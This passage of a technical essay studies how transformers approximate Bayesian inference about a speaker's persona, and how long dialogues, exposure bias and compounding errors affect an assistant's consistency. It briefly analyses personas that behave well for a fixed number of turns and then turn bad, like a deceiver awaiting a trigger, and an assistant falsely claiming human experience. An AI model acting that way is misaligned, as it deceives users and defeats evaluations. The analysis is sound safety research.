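In another experiment, the sequence could come from any of three families of sources, and the predictors had to infer which. Of these tasks, this one is the most like inferring what kind of speaker is talking. After four tokens, the transformer's gap was about 0.02 bits with two layers, compared with 0.005 bits in one run and 0.003 in the other with four layers.

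Feder and Urbanke also tested transformers on sequences that their training would practically never have produced. In one test, they shuffled the labels of a source whose tokens stand for pairs of values, so that the two values no longer changed independently. The exact predictor has no hypothesis that fits such a source. At best, it can predict each value from its own previous value, so it never uses the relationship between the two values. This causes an excess loss that persists however long the sequence is. Feder and Urbanke calculate it by adding up the uncertainty about each value given its own previous value, then subtracting the uncertainty about the pair given the whole previous pair. For one version of the test, the result is 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's excess loss was 2.299 bits per token and the transformer's was 2.309.

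Almost any behaviour on these prefixes would have satisfied the bound $d/w$, but the transformer stayed close to the exact predictor. This suggests it had learned something like the general calculation and not just the answers for familiar sequences. The match was weaker early in the sequence. After 32 tokens, the gap was 0.209 bits with two layers and 0.062 bits with four.

The same result also shows that a predictor can come close to the exact one and still be wrong. Both predictors kept losing more than two bits per token because the true source was not among their hypotheses. If post-training has produced an assistant unlike any speaker in the training text, a base model reading its transcript could make the best possible use of its hypotheses and still predict badly, and more turns would not fix this. Feder and Urbanke expect language models to show the same pattern on unfamiliar text,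 but they have not tested it.

The source can also change partway through a sequence, which is another kind of mismatch. After 256 tokens, Feder and Urbanke replaced the rules that govern both values in each pair. The predictors had trained only on sources that never change, so they treated the new tokens as more evidence about the old source. The transformer was still losing an extra 0.35 bits per token 768 tokens later, and it recovered about as slowly as the exact predictor. A model whose predictions assumed that speakers never change would be similarly slow to adjust when a patient assistant became impatient. Human text contains many speakers who do change, so a language model could learn to allow for such changes.

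A further test, by Feder and Urbanke, is especially relevant to turn 50. It examined how transformers predict what follows a token that is appearing for the first time in a sequence. In one source, each token has its own list of likely successors, but all the lists derive from a hidden ranking of generally popular tokens, so what has followed other tokens helps predict what will follow the new one. In a second source, the lists have nothing useful in common. Transformers trained on the first source used the evidence from other tokens and came within 0.015 bits of the exact predictor at every length and setting tested. Those trained on the second correctly ignored that evidence and spread their predictions almost evenly.

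A good predictor should do the same with a speaker. It should apply what it has seen of the speaker on one subject to another subject if the two go together in training text, and not otherwise.

### Weaker results under distribution shift

Transformers don't always stay close to exact inference when the data change. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on synthetic datasets to infer the hidden variables of standard statistical models. They compared the transformers' samples with reference samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method. They scored the match by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart, where 0.5 means it can't and 1 means it always can.

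| Statistical model | Score on synthetic datasets | Score on real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models | 0.657 | 0.648 |
| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 0.751 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.825 | 0.881 |

The reference method uses the same statistical model on the same data, so a poor score reflects the network's inference and not a wrong choice of model. Going from synthetic to real data made no difference for the first type of model but clearly hurt the second. The real datasets may also be harder for other reasons. In a separate test, Reuter and colleagues found that performance stayed fairly stable under small shifts in the data and worsened as the shifts grew.

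Mittal and colleagues separated the effect of unfamiliar data from the effect of a wrong model. They trained networks to fit a small nonlinear regression model, then tested them on curves from a different kind of process. With the better of their two training methods, the prediction error was 0.155. When they trained on curves from the test process but kept the same regression model, the error fell to 0.066. The regression model was equally wrong in both cases, so more than half of the original error came from not having trained the network on such curves. The other training method had an error of 14.7, but it also did badly on nonlinear regression even when the test data matched the training data, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliar data.

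It is unclear why Feder and Urbanke's transformers did so much better. One possible reason is that their tests changed the source but not the basic calculation, so the network still counted the same kinds of events and applied the same rule to the counts. A regression dataset of an unfamiliar shape may require calculations that the network never performed in training. If so, a dialogue that combines ordinary turns in a new way is safer than one whose turns are themselves strange.

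### Testing consistency without knowing the right answer

None of these comparisons is possible for a full language model, because nobody can compute the exact prediction. But some properties hold for every exact Bayesian predictor, whatever its prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, approach the question through one of them, the martingale property. It applies when the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. On average, a predictor should then not expect its own next observation to change its prediction:

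$$P(x_{t+1}=b\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\sum_c P(x_{t+1}=c\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,P(x_{t+2}=b\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,c)$$

Suppose a coin has come up heads in three of four tosses, and the predictor started with every bias equally likely. Its probability of heads on the next toss is now 2/3. After another head it would be 5/7, and after a tail 4/7. The average of these, weighted by the predictor's current probabilities, is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac23$, which equals its current probability of heads, so the property holds. If the predictor instead jumped to 80% after another head but still moved to 4/7 after a tail, the average would be about 72%. No prior could justify this, so a researcher could tell that the updating was wrong without knowing anything about the coin.

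Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A predictor that always answers 2/3 passes perfectly but has learned nothing. The test can therefore show that a model's updating is inconsistent, but not that the model has identified the right speaker.

It also doesn't apply directly to most dialogues, because the order of turns usually matters. A researcher could construct a dialogue where order shouldn't matter, for example by asking an assistant about ten unrelated everyday dilemmas. An ideal predictor's expectations about an eleventh answer would barely depend on the order of the first ten. Fan notes that real transformers can be sensitive to the order of examples even when the ideal predictor is not. If reordering the first ten changed a model's predictions a lot, that would suggest the model was not simply adding up evidence about one character.

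There is also a more basic limit. A transformer has a Bayesian ideal to approximate only if its training data are fresh draws from a stable family of sources, and Feder and Urbanke expect the correspondence between transformer and ideal to fail otherwise. Web text meets this condition only roughly, because pages are duplicated and fashions change.

### From artificial sources to personas

Like the hidden parameters in these experiments, a persona stays fairly constant throughout a text, affects many parts of it and can only be inferred from what the speaker writes. The results therefore make it plausible that a large language model has learned to combine evidence about speakers across subjects. However, both the tasks and the networks were tiny. Feder and Urbanke used sources with at most 64 symbols and transformers with at most 26 million parameters. Current assistants are much larger, which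 should help, but human character is also much more complicated than a table of transition probabilities.

Feder and Urbanke point out that agreement in loss also does not establish that the transformer internally computes a distribution over sources. They offer a plausible mechanism in which attention adds up the relevant counts and the other layers turn these into a forecast. For the task with three families, the calculation would add up the evidence for each family and convert the totals into probabilities, as in the formula for log odds. But a network could get similar results in another way, and it might then fail on different inputs.

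Almost all of these measurements are averages over whole sequences or many tokens. For an assistant, the important errors may be in replies to which the exact predictor assigns very low probability. A transformer could be within 0.01 bits of the exact predictor on every prefix and still give such replies tens of times too much probability.

Post-training adds another difficulty, because the finished assistant is no longer trying to match the training text. One common objective rewards good replies while penalising departures from the starting model. Fan gives the standard solution for its optimum:

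$$\pi^*(y\mid h)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid h)\,e^{r(y\mid h)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward for reply $y$ after prefix $h$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has the form of a Bayesian update, where the starting model is the prior and the reward acts as evidence. If the starting model makes a harmful reply a hundred times too likely relative to a good one after some prefix, the ideal post-trained model keeps that hundredfold error in its odds unless the rewards after that prefix compensate. Post-training on short conversations includes few prefixes like those at turn 50, so the correction there also depends on generalization.

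In the running example, the evidence about the assistant's patience and honesty should add up to a reliable inference, because it comes from many ordinary turns and human text contains many examples of how patient and honest people behave. It may be harder to tell whether the speaker is a human expert, a well-made AI product or a fictional machine with a secret. If all three would have written much the same first 49 turns, nearly every term in the sum is close to zero, and the log odds at turn 50 are about where they started.

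Apart from any explicit statement that the speaker is an AI, even an exact predictor would have only its prior to rely on there, so it would spread its probability over several quite different answers. A network that gave one of them with near certainty might sound more consistent, but it would be treating 49 uninformative turns as evidence.

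## What changes when the dialogue outgrows the training examples

The running example may be unfamiliar in length as well as in its combination of subjects. A model trained on thousands of dialogues that mix bugs, distress and questions about AI could still predict badly at turn 60 if all of those dialogues ended by turn 20.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which proposes five tests of how networks combine parts, treats these as separate abilities. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, as in SCAN's test with "jump twice". Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training. A longer sequence is always a new combination too, so a single failure at turn 60 doesn't show which ability is missing. Comparing four kinds of dialogue would help to tell them apart:

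| | Familiar length | New length |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | 15 turns on a bug | 60 turns on a bug |
| New combination | A bug, distress and the assistant's nature in 15 turns | The running example |

### What short dialogues cannot settle

Suppose that no training dialogue runs past $L$ turns. Let $g$ be a persona that behaves well for ever, and $g_L$ one that behaves well for $L$ turns and badly after that. Both fit the training data $D$ equally well, so the odds between them stay the same, as they did for the deceiver waiting for a trigger:

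$$\frac{P(g\mid D)}{P(g_L\mid D)}=\frac{P(g)}{P(g_L)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid g)}{P(D\mid g_L)}=\frac{P(g)}{P(g_L)}$$

If no training dialogue goes past turn $L$, the model's prediction at turn $L+1$ depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. A million more dialogues of the same length would not help, because they would not include turn $L+1$ either.

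In practice, training dialogues become rarer with length rather than stopping at a sharp limit. If $n$ of them reach turn 60 and none goes wrong there, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate at that turn is below roughly $3/n$. Showing by counting alone that the rate is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 such dialogues, and few of WildChat's conversations get past even turn ten.

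The commenter who doubted in 2023 that "behaves well for ever" is among a model's hypotheses made a related point, and an example shows how much predictions can depend on whether that hypothesis is included. Suppose a speaker has a fixed chance $q$ of a lapse at each turn. One predictor starts with all values of $q$ equally likely. After $n$ good turns, its probability that the next $m$ turns will pass without a lapse is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. Another predictor puts half of its prior on $q=0$ and spreads the rest evenly. The table shows each predictor's probabilities after 60 good turns.

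| Prior | No lapse in the next 60 turns | No lapse in the next 600 turns | No lapse ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lapse rates equally likely | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Half on a lapse rate of exactly zero | 99.2% | 98.5% | 98.4% |

Both predictors apply perfect inference to the same evidence. The even prior is far too pessimistic about real speakers, but any prior that puts no weight on a value of exactly zero gives the same 0% in the last column.

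One reply is that a model could learn from documents other than assistant dialogues that speakers mostly keep the same personality, and apply this rule to assistants. Novels run to a hundred thousand tokens or more, and a detective who is sarcastic in the first chapter is usually still sarcastic in the last. Chat logs can follow the same people for years.

This argument is fairly convincing for voice and manner, but less so for conduct. Helpers in novels can betray the people they help, and sixty turns of good behavior might even make a betrayal more likely. Logs are better evidence, although they seldom record how a helper behaves under pressure.

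A network also learns from a novel only as much as fits into its training window, the longest stretch of text it processes at once. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* that developers generally pretrain on short stretches and then continue training on longer ones. They use a checkpoint of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, that had trained only on windows of 4,000 tokens, or ten turns of the running example. Such a model can learn how characters persist for longer than that only in the later long-context stage.

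### Why a transformer can fail at a new length

A network may have learned the right rule and still be unable to apply it to a longer input. A transformer collects information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages, and the weights are called attention. Most transformers also use a position encoding to represent where each token is. The simplest kind is a separate learned vector for each position, so a network trained on texts of up to 2,000 tokens has no trained vector for position 2,001. Other kinds encode the distance between two tokens, but a distance of 20,000 is also new to a network trained only on short texts.

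Attention can also spread too thin. Each token gets a score, and its weight is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 and every other token scores 0. The relevant token receives 60% of the attention among 2,000 tokens, but 11% among 24,000 with the same scores. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length largely fixes this. The relevant token would then receive about 63% among 24,000 tokens.

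A third cause is an algorithm that works only on short inputs. A network can copy a string by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and writing whatever followed it. This works as long as no token repeats, but a repeated token can lead the network to the wrong place, and long strings usually contain more repeats.

### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give a theory of length generalization, also called productivity, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their idealized learner has a window of $n$ tokens. It chooses one of the simplest transformers that give the right output on every input up to length $n/2$. They prove that, for a certain class of tasks, the chosen transformer is also right on inputs up to length $n$ once $n$ is large enough.

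In the proof, the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms to consider. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, and training that reaches this length eliminates it. Of the two personas, "behave well for 60 turns" would be a wrong algorithm of this kind, and only data from beyond turn 60 could eliminate it. Without that data, a preference for simplicity might still favour the persona that never changes, because that persona doesn't need to count turns.

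The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first quantitative bounds on that length. In the cases studied, a transformer generalizes to longer inputs when its internal behaviour on the shorter training inputs can simulate its behaviour on the longer ones.

For any task covered by Huang and colleagues' guarantee, if one cuts an input in half, everything the second half needs from the first fits into a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In the running example, the first half has 12,000 tokens, so a tally of some event in it needs at most 14 bits, while a word-for-word copy needs about 21,600 bits at 1.8 bits per token. The guarantee covers tallies, but not copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers.

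Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150, counting an answer as correct only if every step was right. The theory predicted that the transformers would handle longer strings in 13 of the languages. They did so in those 13 and failed in the other four. The researchers chose the training settings partly by performance on strings of up to 100 symbols, so only the strings of 101 to 150 symbols were a fair test.

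One of the failures is on a task that looks trivial. Given a string of a's, b's and e's, the network has to decide whether the last symbol other than e is a b, so it must remember the latest a or b and ignore any number of e's. An assistant does something similar when it keeps track of whether the latest fix worked, or whether the user still wants advice or has asked it just to listen. The network does extend to longer strings when the task is to decide which of two symbols is more common. Comparing how often a speaker has been frank with how often they have flattered is a task of that kind.

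This is encouraging for inference about the speaker, which mostly consists of adding up evidence. However, attention computes averages. A network that had learned only the average evidence per turn could be used to tell which persona was most likely, but not how much more likely it was than the others, and the probability of a rare harmful reply depends on that difference. Generalizing from these tiny networks to a pretrained model is also a big step.

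### Deeper problems and broader ones

The stages of a language model's training may differ in how they affect its ability to handle new lengths and new settings. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested length and setting separately in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic word problems in which they could vary the number of operations (depth) and the story around them, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school (breadth). They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

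After pretraining on problems with 2 to 10 operations, the model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations if it had 128 attempts at each, but it almost always failed on problems with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then improved its results in that range and also on problems with 15 to 20, even though this training included none with that many operations.

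To test breadth, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of every depth in one kind of story, but only on two-operation problems in another. They then used reinforcement learning on both stories at all depths. This training failed on the second story when that story made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, performance improved greatly, even on problems with 20 operations.

The second story resembles assistant dialogue if a model has seen long novels but mainly short transcripts. The result suggests that a modest number of short transcripts in pretraining could be enough for later training to build on. But the later training included deep problems in the second story, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would apply what it knows about long texts to dialogue without training on any long dialogues. The percentages probably don't transfer to web-scale corpora. Depth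 also differs from length, since a sixty-turn dialogue may not require a long chain of reasoning at any turn.

### How far long-context training has moved the limit

The training method affects how well a model handles inputs longer than those it was trained on. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a transformer with 400 million parameters on 2,000-token windows and tested it on inputs two to four times as long. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking a network's parameters during training, scores peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then fell. Without weight decay, the peak was 55% higher and came at 44,000 steps, but the score fell to almost half of that peak by the end of training. Scores fell because the network was adapting too closely to its training length.

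Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. Vasylenko and colleagues modified the attention in the SmolLM3 checkpoint and continued training the model with dropout, still on 4,000-token windows. The model could then find a single planted fact in texts 64 times that length without error. The result is impressive, though the test is easy. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that reliably extending models to much longer texts remains hard, even with careful tuning of position encodings.

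Developers therefore raise the limit mostly by training on longer texts, and it has risen a lot. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have windows of up to a million tokens. But a model may not use all of its window well. Its effective context length is the longest input on which it still performs adequately. On RULER, a 2024 benchmark the paper cites, this was rarely more than half the advertised length for most models of the time.

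Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on *ATLAS*, a benchmark with inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. The models' overall scores were on average 24.3% lower for the whole range than for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%. Some of these losses arose because the benchmark cut the middle out of inputs that were too long for a model's context window.

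The losses also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for retrieving particular items fell from 88 to 47 over the longer range, but the model still scored 98 at learning from many labelled examples in the prompt. Inferring a speaker's character from many turns seems closer to learning from examples than to retrieval. Some models were worse at learning from examples, though, and models differed more on that task over the full range than over the shorter one.

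*Beyond Context Length* examines why some long inputs are harder than others of the same length. Qin and colleagues gave four models 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured how dispersed the evidence for each answer was, using the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. When the evidence was widely dispersed, scores were 2.0 percentage points lower on the longer texts in a task (75th percentile) than on the shorter ones (25th percentile). When the evidence was close together, they were 1.1 points lower. Both declines are small, although Qin and colleagues call the first one sharp. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the questions may contribute.

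A model can also avoid long inputs. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, fine-tuned a small model to read a document in pieces and pass subtasks to copies of itself, with at most 8,000 tokens in view. On a test that requires combining scattered information, it matched GPT-5.4, which had a million-token window, once documents exceeded 40,000 tokens. An assistant that handled conversations this way would keep its inputs at a familiar length, but its replies would depend on which parts it chose to reread, which could bring back the problems of a predictor with limited memory.

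### Where sixty turns fall

The running example is 24,000 tokens long, or 2.4% of a million-token window. It is shorter than any text in Qin and colleagues' benchmark and near the lower end of the range in *ATLAS*. A current model should have little trouble reading it, but it is six times the training length of a model trained only on 4,000-token windows.

However, the evidence in the example is unusually spread out. Suppose a good answer at turn 50 depends on turn 4, where the user mentioned a sister, and on turn 49. Of the 47 other earlier turns, 44 lie between these two, so the dispersion is 44/47, or about 0.94. The benchmark's median is 0.39 among questions whose evidence is in more than one place. Evidence about the assistant's character is even more scattered, since it runs through every turn, but much of it is redundant. Overlooking turn 4 could spoil an answer about the sister but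 would hardly change an estimate of how patient the assistant is.

The identification problem depends on how many turns assistants behave well for in the training data, so a larger context window does not solve it. Training on long books and code can teach a network to use information from turn 4 at turn 50. To learn how assistants behave at turn 50, it needs long assistant dialogues or a general rule that speakers keep behaving as they have so far. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that post-training on dialogues somewhat longer than those the model already handles would be a good way to extend its range.

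A million-token window holds 2,500 turns of 400 tokens each, so the software lets users continue a conversation far beyond the lengths for which there are many training examples.

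## What happens when the model's own turns become its evidence

Suppose that at turn 12 of the running example the assistant writes, "I hit this same bug at my last job." From turn 13 on, that sentence is part of the prefix, and it is strong evidence about who is speaking. If the model had given a 95% probability to the speaker being an AI and 5% to a human expert, and a human expert is 200 times as likely to write such a sentence, the probability of an AI drops to about 9%. The other turns fit both speakers about equally well, so they do little to reverse this. When the user asks at turn 50 what the conversation has been like for the assistant, the most likely answer is one a human would give.

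An exact Bayesian predictor would write a given sentence only as often as its mixture of possible speakers warrants, so its own sentences would be as good evidence as anyone else's. A real network might write the sentence ten times too often, then update on it as if that frequency were correct.

### Exposure bias

During pretraining, a base model always conditions on text that somebody else wrote. If it would have continued a sentence badly, that has no effect on the next prediction, because the next prefix contains the author's words and not the model's. When the model generates text, its prefixes contain its own words. Exposure bias is this mismatch. With $A(h)$ for the amortization gap on a prefix $h$, the two situations involve different averages:

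$$\text{in training: }\ \mathbb E_{h\sim\text{others' text}}[A(h)]\qquad\qquad \text{in use: }\ \mathbb E_{h\sim\text{the model's own text}}[A(h)]$$

Pretraining directly lowers the average gap between the model's predictions and the training distribution only for prefixes taken from training text, not for prefixes the model wrote. If the gap were zero on every prefix, the model's text would have the same distribution as the training text, and the two averages would be equal. If it isn't zero, the model's text contains oddities that human text lacks. Predictions after an odd prefix are probably worse, which can make the next prefix even odder.

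Reinforcement learning reduces the mismatch because it scores replies that the model produced. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces this remedy to Ranzato and others (2015), who aimed to teach models to correct their mistakes instead of adding to them. But reinforcement learning covers only the kinds of dialogue that developers include in training, and a model trained on its own short dialogues has still never conditioned on fifty of its own turns.

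### How correct updating can preserve a slip

Better inference doesn't necessarily remove the effect of a slip that is already in the prefix. For example, a careful speaker might make an error on 1% of turns and a careless one on 30%. The predictor initially assigns a 95% probability to the speaker being careful, and ten correct turns raise this to nearly 100%. The table shows what happens if the turns after that are all errors.

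| Errors after the ten correct turns | Probability of the careless speaker | Chance of an error on the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 60% | 18% |
| 3 | 98% | 29% |

These predictions are exactly Bayesian, and they are right for human text, where someone who has just made three errors in a row is probably careless. An isolated error does little harm, because later correct turns outweigh it. In this example, the evidence favours the careful speaker as long as errors occur on fewer than about 9% of turns. A cluster of errors can shift the predictor's estimate to the careless speaker. It then makes errors on 30% of turns, which keeps the estimate there.

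Yet an exact predictor's dialogues would not get worse on average. Sampling from it is equivalent to choosing one speaker at the start, so its average error rate would be $0.95\times1\%+0.05\times30\%=2.45\%$ at every turn, with the errors concentrated in a few bad dialogues. If a real model's average error rate rises as dialogues go on, something else must be causing it. The network may be adding errors of its own and treating them as evidence about the speaker, it may be handling long inputs badly, or the training text may contain speakers who get worse.

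### The dispute over compounding errors

Researchers have argued for years about whether small errors inevitably ruin long outputs. The best-known argument that they do comes from Yann LeCun's slides for a 2023 debate. Sinha and colleagues point out that it assumes each step is correct with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the model never corrects itself. The chance of an output with no errors after $T$ steps is then $p^T$, which falls exponentially as $T$ grows.

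The same formula can also support optimism. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to $s$ is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% chance of success, this gives a maximum task length of 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. Whether decay makes a task infeasible depends on the accuracy of each step relative to the number of steps needed.

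An older argument comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with showing that total error can grow with the square of the length of the run. This is because one mistake takes the learner into situations that the expert never encountered, where in the worst case it does badly for the rest of the run. Suppose a dialogue has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each turn and never recovers once it does. The expected number of bad turns is about 1.8 over 60 turns and about 7 over 120, almost four times as many. If each mistake spoiled only one turn, the expected numbers would be 0.06 and 0.12.

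Foster and colleagues show that this quadratic cost is not inevitable. They analyse training with logarithmic loss, the loss used in language modelling, and first assume that the expert is deterministic, which means it always acts the same way in the same situation. Their guarantee combines two bounds:

$$\text{shortfall}\le 4R\,D^2,\qquad D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here the shortfall is the expert's expected total score minus the learner's, and $R$ is the highest possible total. $D^2$, the squared Hellinger distance, measures how much the distribution of the learner's whole runs differs from the expert's, from 0 for identical to 2 for no overlap. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, $n$ is the number of complete expert runs in the data, and $\delta$ is the probability that the second bound fails. The length of a run doesn't appear explicitly, but if each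 turn can earn up to one point, $R$ equals the number of turns, so the bound grows linearly rather than quadratically.

The proof works because the learner and the expert follow the same path until the learner first departs from it. The expert's runs are therefore enough to measure the chance that the learner ever departs. Low logarithmic loss on whole runs keeps this chance small, though a departure may still be disastrous.

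The guarantee has three conditions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. It must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, because a separate policy for each step brings back the quadratic dependence on length. The expert must be deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random, as human writers effectively do, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of the length even with shared parameters. It grows only linearly if mistakes are recoverable, which roughly means that one unusual action changes the final score little if the expert takes over afterwards.

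| Argument | What it assumes about slips | What follows a slip | Result for a run of $T$ turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Same chance at every turn, independent | No recovery | Chance of a clean run falls as $p^T$ |
| Ross and Bagnell | Low average error in situations the expert meets | At worst, every later turn is bad | Cost can grow as $T^2$ |
| Foster and colleagues, deterministic expert | Log loss, shared parameters, expert representable | At worst, every later turn is bad | Cost grows at most as $T$ |
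| Foster and colleagues, random expert | The same | One action changes the score little | Runs needed grow as $T$, instead of $T^2$ |

This guarantee may be much weaker for assistants. $n$ counts complete runs, and complete 60-turn dialogues are scarce. The distance $D^2$ also includes every difference in word choice. With an amortization gap of 0.01 nats per token, spread evenly over 24,000 tokens, the distributions over whole dialogues would barely overlap and the bound would allow any loss. Most of those differences would be harmless, such as a preference for one synonym over another. The bound is more useful for a coarser question, such as whether each turn is in character, but then the evidence has to come from long dialogues in which someone has judged each turn.

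Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert that made a simulated stick figure walk, and the networks' shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the walk. The shortfall did grow with length in a task closer to text, where a transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the correct order. They attribute this to the expert's behaviour becoming more complex as sequences get longer, and a measure of the expert network's complexity rose accordingly. A model's shortfall may therefore grow over a dialogue in which later turns depend on more and more earlier details, but may not grow over one that only continues in the same way.

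### Leaving character and coming back

The assumption about recovery has a large effect, which a model with two states can show. Suppose that at each turn, an assistant in character has a chance $a$ of slipping out of it, and an assistant out of character has a chance $b$ of returning. If it starts in character, the probability that it is out of character after $t$ turns is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\Bigl(1-(1-a-b)^t\Bigr)$$

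If a model has a 1% chance of slipping out of character on each turn and never returns, $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of dialogues are still in character after 100 turns. If it has a 20% chance of returning on each turn after a slip, the share of dialogues that are out of character levels off at $0.01/0.21$, or about 4.8%.

| Turns | Out of character, no return | Out of character, 2% return | Out of character, 20% return |
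|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| 60 | 45% | 28% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 33% | 4.8% |

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Either halving the slip rate to 0.5% or doubling the return rate to 40% would reduce the share from 4.8% to 2.4%. A safety test that measured only how often an assistant slips would therefore not be enough to predict its long-run behaviour.

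Recovery doesn't prevent the first slip. Even with a 20% return rate, 63% of dialogues contain at least one slip in 100 turns. That hardly matters if slips are just awkward sentences, but if a slip can be an instruction that gets somebody hurt, the slip rate matters much more than the return rate.

The model also assumes that both rates stay the same whatever has happened so far, but for a language model every turn out of character is further evidence for staying out. Suppose the chance of returning is 20% on the first turn after a slip and halves with each further turn. The chance of never returning is then

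$$(1-0.2)(1-0.1)(1-0.05)(1-0.025)\cdots\approx 0.65$$

A dialogue can return from a slip at any turn, but about two thirds of slips are permanent. A dialogue that returns can slip again, so every dialogue eventually gets stuck.

### Repetition loops

Repetition is the simplest case of a self-reinforcing state. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating the same phrase. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional 2023 debate about AI safety, discusses this as the "repetition trap". One character uses it to illustrate how a system that does well on familiar text can produce garbage elsewhere. The other replies that the loop isn't competent pursuit of a bad goal, because a trivial program could produce the same output.

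Both points seem right, but accurate predictions can also keep the trap going after an early mistake. Human documents in which a sentence appears twenty times in a row are mostly song lyrics, log files or jokes, and in these a twenty-first repetition is quite likely. The network's important mistake comes earlier, when it assigns too much probability to the second or third repetition.

Loops can repeat a theme as well as exact words. A commenter on the debate built systems from several linked prompts and reported that some kinds of text replicated themselves, either exactly or in theme, until they took over the system. The commenter suggested that a person whose idea kept failing would notice and use it less, whereas the model only continues the text. This account is anecdotal, but it fits a finding cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) that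 models that repeatedly paraphrased their own output ended up alternating between two versions.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's past mistakes cause new ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models had nearly perfect accuracy on the first turn. But even for the best model in this test, Qwen3 32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, this would have taken 69 turns.

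The accuracy of individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total cannot explain the decline. To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, but larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, even for the largest models.

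Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. As in the example of the careless speaker, the model may be continuing the record of someone who is bad at sums. On this interpretation, the errors persist because of in-context learning, so it is unsurprising that larger models still showed the effect. Because the experimenters wrote the inserted errors, however, they tested only how a model responds to errors in its record. The other half of the feedback loop is how often a model makes such errors unprompted.

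Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning before each answer, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Removing the history also reduced the effect in models without this mode, which supports the second explanation. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

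These results are encouraging for the 29 turns of debugging in the running example, because an assistant that reasons can test the date function again whatever it said earlier. They are less encouraging for the turns about the assistant's nature, because the correct answer to "will you remember this?" depends partly on what kind of speaker has been talking, while the correct answer to a sum does not. Ignoring the earlier turns would protect an assistant from its own mistakes but would also discard the evidence that was supposed to keep its character consistent.

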